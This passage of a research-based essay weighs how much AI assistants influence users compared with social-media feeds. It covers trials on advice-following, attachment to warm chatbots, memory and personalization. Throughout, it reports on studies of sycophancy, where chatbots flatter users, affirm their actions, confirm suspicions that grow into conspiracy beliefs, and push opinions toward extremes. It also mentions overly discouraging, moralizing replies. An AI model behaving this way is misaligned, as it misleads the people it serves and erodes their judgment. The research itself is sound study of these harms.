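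The same release made ChatGPT draw more on the information it had about each user. AP had reported in December 2025 that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted more work on personalization. Personalization may bring back some of the flattery that better training removes. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, 14 models agreed inappropriately 7 percentage points more often on average. The models received no new training, so this effect could occur even if a company never used approval as a reward.

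Companies now report on sycophancy in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's safety and behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. But the newer model gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model that gives less weight to what users say may also fail to change its mind when they are right.

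These safeguards mostly deal with single replies, and Anthropic acknowledges that they can miss a pattern that develops over many exchanges. The company says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next, yet potentially disempowering conversations became more common in its feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. This increase may have occurred because different users gave feedback or because people began to confide in Claude more.

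### Does flattery change people or only confirm them?

An assistant that only repeats what users already think can still influence them by strengthening their opinions. Suppose two neighbours rate a planned cycle lane at 60 and 40 out of 100. Each discusses it with an assistant that takes their side, and they end up at 70 and 30. Their average is still 50, so a study that measured only the average would find no effect, although the gap between them has doubled. Most of the persuasion experiments had the model argue for a fixed position, which is a poor way to detect this kind of influence.

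Conversations with Claude fit the idea that confirmation can change people. Sharma and colleagues examined cases of possible belief distortion and found that Claude rarely invented the false belief. More often, a user brought a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on the answer. Some people began by wondering whether someone was watching them and went on to describe a conspiracy of relatives, colleagues and intelligence agencies. In most groups of such conversations, the potential for distortion grew as they continued.

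Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of these people would have reached the same beliefs alone or with a web forum. Trials can provide better evidence on this, and Yang and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence.

Flattery can also affect what people do without changing their opinions, as with the man who had already decided to invest in his friend's restaurant. Some of Claude's users asked it to write messages to a partner and sent them unchanged. Their feelings about the relationship may have stayed the same, but they sent words they wouldn't have chosen, and some later wrote, "it wasn't me".

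*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes other users who noticed the flattery and decided to use the assistant only for practical tasks. That protects them but may also distort the feedback. If people who dislike flattery stop asking for personal advice, a larger share of the ratings on personal advice will come from people who enjoy flattery.

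## Do trust and long acquaintance give an assistant influence that a feed lacks?

Campaigners seldom get more than a few minutes with a voter. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes argues that this limits how far anyone can persuade the public. Most of the propaganda effects that Barnes reviewed came from very small doses, such as a few minutes of television a week. A spouse has thousands of hours, and Barnes thinks that friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than campaigns do. Barnes therefore compares an assistant that people use every day to a spouse rather than an advertisement.

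If that is right, the failures of advertisers and canvassers are weak evidence about assistants, because software can give every user as much time as they want. But Barnes acknowledges that good data on how much partners change each other's minds are hard to get. Couples often agree about politics, but many agreed before they met.

Time can't be the whole explanation either, since people have also spent plenty of it on feeds. Barnes's argument concerns time with someone who responds to you personally. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) compared recommenders with language models that adapt to each user. They expected both technologies to encourage overuse and narrow what people see. Language models also tend to agree with whoever is asking, and they warned that personalized models might combine the worst of both technologies.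 This was a forecast, but researchers have since run randomized trials lasting from a single conversation to four weeks.

### Asking for advice

People ask assistants for personal advice, such as whether to leave a job, that they rarely seek from a feed. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

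The control group's figure suggests that people say yes to this question rather easily. Some may also have been planning to do what the chatbot advised. For example, someone who asks how to sleep better may already intend to drink less coffee. Everyone in the trial who discussed a problem got advice, so the trial can't show how many people did something they wouldn't have done without the advice.

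Still, people followed the advice on serious matters too. Among those with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed it. The rate was also above 60% for advice that a language model classified as high-stakes.

Luettgau and colleagues measured behaviour but relied on participants' own reports. A filter checked every reply and replaced any that looked harmful, so participants received mostly sound advice, and the trial does not show whether they would have followed bad advice as readily. Those who discussed a problem had no lasting gain in well-being over those who discussed a hobby.

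The experiments on feeds didn't measure decisions of this kind. A feed may well influence them less, but nobody has made the comparison.

### When the adviser agrees

An assistant trained on approval may give worse advice than GPT-4o gave in that trial, because people like to hear that they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then asked 800 people to discuss with a chatbot a real conflict from their lives. Some got a chatbot that affirmed what they had done, and others got one that didn't.

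Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in a study published in *Science* that people who talked with an affirming chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a 7-point scale than a comparison group did. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The paper also reports a further experiment, which brought the total to 2,405 participants.

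The affirming chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may be why people felt less need to make amends. Part of the difference may also have come from the other chatbot, if it made people doubt themselves. People reported their judgments and intentions just after one conversation, and nobody checked who later apologized.

Agreement can also change political opinions. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Chatbots that agreed with people made their attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. This is good evidence that people can move apart as the two neighbours did in the made-up cycle lane example. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than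 average* describes a similar effect on people's opinion of themselves, and quotes the researchers' conclusion that people prefer sycophantic chatbots and do not notice the sycophancy.

A longer trial did not reproduce the effect on self-image. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The suggested topics involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves no higher relative to the average person than people with the neutral one did, and they were just as willing to admit they might be wrong.

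Participants did report stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that rewarded a chatbot for being chosen in this way would be rewarding it for making people feel understood.

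### What people tell an assistant, and what it remembers

A recommender's logs may show that a woman lingered on a job advertisement, but not why. She might tell an assistant the reason, for example that she is afraid of her manager.

People seem willing to confide in chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked participants in a four-week trial how comfortable they felt sharing personal information with a chatbot. Their average rating was 68 out of 100, well above their ratings for feeling understood by it or relying on it.

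If an assistant's influence came from having information about its users, memory should increase that influence a good deal. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this with 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and character, and a third received no background information.

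People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, but personalization did not speed this up. People whose chatbot had a memory disclosed slightly more, about 3.3 pieces of personal information per conversation compared with 3.0, a difference that just missed statistical significance. At the end of the first day, people with either personalized version were less inclined to follow the advice than people with the unpersonalized one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know you too soon may feel intrusive. However, the version with a memory had nothing stored yet, so the instructions to personalize its replies may have put people off.

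Kirk and colleagues also gave half of their chatbots a memory. People noticed it easily, but it had little effect on attachment and none on well-being. Luettgau and colleagues found the clearest benefit of personal information. They gave some chatbots people's survey answers, which raised the share who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

So memory adds a little, much as personal data did in political persuasion. Most of the growth in closeness came from repeated use, which doesn't require a chatbot to remember its users. Memory built up over years might matter more than memory from a few weeks.

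### One voice or many

Someone who reads about a question in a feed sees posts by many people, who often disagree, whereas an assistant gives one answer. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* draws the same contrast between assistants and search engines, which list several sources for the user to weigh, and argues that people are less likely to check a single fluent answer.

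Opposing posts in a feed partly cancel out. Suppose a woman reads 100 posts about the cycle lane, and each moves her opinion by 0.1 points. If 55 favour the lane and 45 oppose it, she moves 1 point toward favouring it. If one adviser makes 100 equally small pushes in the same direction, she moves 10 points. Later pushes would probably have less effect than earlier ones, but an assistant that usually agrees with her does keep pushing her toward the side she started on.

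People can come to trust voices in a feed too. A man who has watched the same YouTuber for ten years may think of her almost as a friend. But a recommender can't change what she says to suit him, whereas training on approval changes what the assistant says.

An assistant's users can still learn from friends, colleagues or television that it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether people would turn away from such sources. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from people close to them. On a 7-point scale, the preference for people was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points compared with 5.70), but they spent just as much time with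 others.

In the DeepMind trial, participants became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice over the five days, except those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile. Every participant used a chatbot, so something else may have caused the drop, such as answering questions about awkward relationships all week.

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) worry about what would happen if people eventually replaced friends with AI. Friends pass on what they have learned from hundreds of other people, so someone who stops consulting a friend also loses what that friend learned from others. Nobody has shown that people are replacing their friends this way. After three weeks, people were still seeing their friends but were a little more willing to take their problems elsewhere.

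### Four weeks with a warm chatbot

Barnes's comparison with a spouse implies that influence grows with attachment. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives the most detailed evidence of how attachment develops. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had their own experiences. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults a version to talk with for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

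The table compares people who had the two warmer versions with people who had the two colder ones. The differences are in points out of 100, except in the last row, and all are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Type | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Attachment | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | Attachment | +6.0 |
| Relying on the chatbot | Attachment | +2.7 |
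| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | Attitude | +14.5 |
| Believing that AI is really conscious | Attitude | +4.9 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | Stated demand | +5.8 |
| Emotional and social health | Well-being | No detectable difference |

Attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked with the moderately warm version, while the warmest one put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version people became most attached to.

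In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. This is somewhat reassuring, because a feed or a chatbot that gets boring will lose influence. But sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same weeks, and it grew faster with the warm versions. In 23% of participants, sadness grew while enjoyment declined. Kirk and colleagues treat this combination as a possible sign of dependence, and estimate that a warm version produced one additional case for every 23 people who used it instead of a cold one.

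The result on consciousness is the closest to ordinary attitude change. In a parallel experiment, 1,506 other people had only one conversation and answered the same questions a month later, and warmth had no detectable effect on their beliefs. The belief changed only with repeated conversations, as Barnes's argument predicts. No chatbot had instructions to argue that AI is conscious, but the warm versions spoke as if they had feelings, which is a kind of testimony on the subject. The trial didn't test whether attachment made people easier to persuade about anything else.

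Attachment also stayed low on average in a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. After one week, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics.

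*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But people chose how much extra time to spend, so growing loneliness may have led them to talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Its main outcomes were loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence and problematic use, none of which measures whether ChatGPT changed anyone's opinions.

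Four weeks is also a short time to get to know an assistant. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, half of whom had used it for more than a year. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. But the study was observational, and only 439 people answered the second survey. Those whose lives had gone better or worse than average may have been less likely to respond.

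### Did anyone come to want something different?

Two of these trials come close to measuring preferences. People who had used warm chatbots were more interested in future AI companionship, and people who had used sycophantic ones were more inclined to ask a chatbot for advice. But Groff's objection also applies, since people may only have discovered something they would have liked all along.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses data from an experiment on a more important kind of desire, people's career goals. Soh and colleagues ran the experiment first with students and then with a national sample. On four days, participants chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy, planned three steps and imagined their future selves. Some did these exercises in conversation with a GPT-4o agent and others in a written journal. Those who talked with the agent ended the programme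 less committed to their career plans.

Lower commitment to a plan could be a benefit if a student drops law because the agent's good question about debt taught them something, or a harm if they lose heart because the agent made every plan sound equally good. It also doesn't mean that the student wants a different career. But the result shows that a few days of conversation can affect how people feel about a major decision, without anyone arguing for a particular choice.

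Like the experiments on feeds, these trials could not establish a change in preferences in the strict sense.

### Is an hour of advice worth an hour of scrolling?

The optimist has a strong reply to Barnes. Many people have scrolled through feeds every day for over a decade, and some have followed the same personalities that whole time. If time and familiarity gave a system great influence, feeds should have it by now. Yet the experiments found small effects, and six months of reranked feeds did not change people much more than one week had. Assistants are newer, and most people have spent far less time with them.

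The trials are a poor guide to how much time people usually spend with assistants. In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, but the researchers had asked for at least five minutes, so the figure mostly reflects that request. The heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes. Fang and colleagues also cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. Kirk and colleagues surveyed British adults before their own trial and found that a third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily.

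Suppose someone spends an hour a day on feeds and 5.32 minutes with an assistant. For the assistant to influence her as much as the feeds do, a minute with it would need about 11 times the effect of a minute of scrolling.

The earlier experiments on political attitudes suggest that this is possible. Nine minutes with GPT-4o moved people's opinions on policy by about 10 points, or 1.1 points a minute. A week with fewer hostile posts on X made people's feelings toward the other party 2.11 points warmer. If they used X for half an hour a day, they spent 210 minutes on it, and the effect was about 0.01 points a minute. But only a tenth of the posts were hostile, so the experiment changed about 21 minutes of reading, which makes the effect 0.1 points a minute. By this count, a minute of argument had about 11 times the effect of a minute of relevant posts.

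Both ratios come to 11 by coincidence, and the second overstates the assistant's advantage because GPT-4o had instructions to persuade people and more than half of its effect disappeared within a month. The two experiments also measured different attitudes. So on politics, a feed's extra hours could easily outweigh an assistant's advantage per minute, particularly for someone who never discusses politics with an assistant.

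The calculation does show that total hours are the wrong measure. An hour of scrolling may include six minutes on politics and nothing on whether a particular woman should leave her husband. If she spends five minutes asking an assistant about that, she has spent more time on the question there than in years of scrolling. The optimist's reply is therefore strongest for political opinions, because people have seen many hours of political content in feeds with little measurable effect. It is much weaker for personal decisions, which feeds have had little chance to influence.

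Kirk and colleagues have evidence that the subject of conversation affects how much people rely on a chatbot. They randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy debates with the chatbot. After one week, the people who discussed personal topics relied on it 7 points more on a 100-point scale. By the fourth week the difference was 10 points, even though they found their conversations less helpful than the policy group did.
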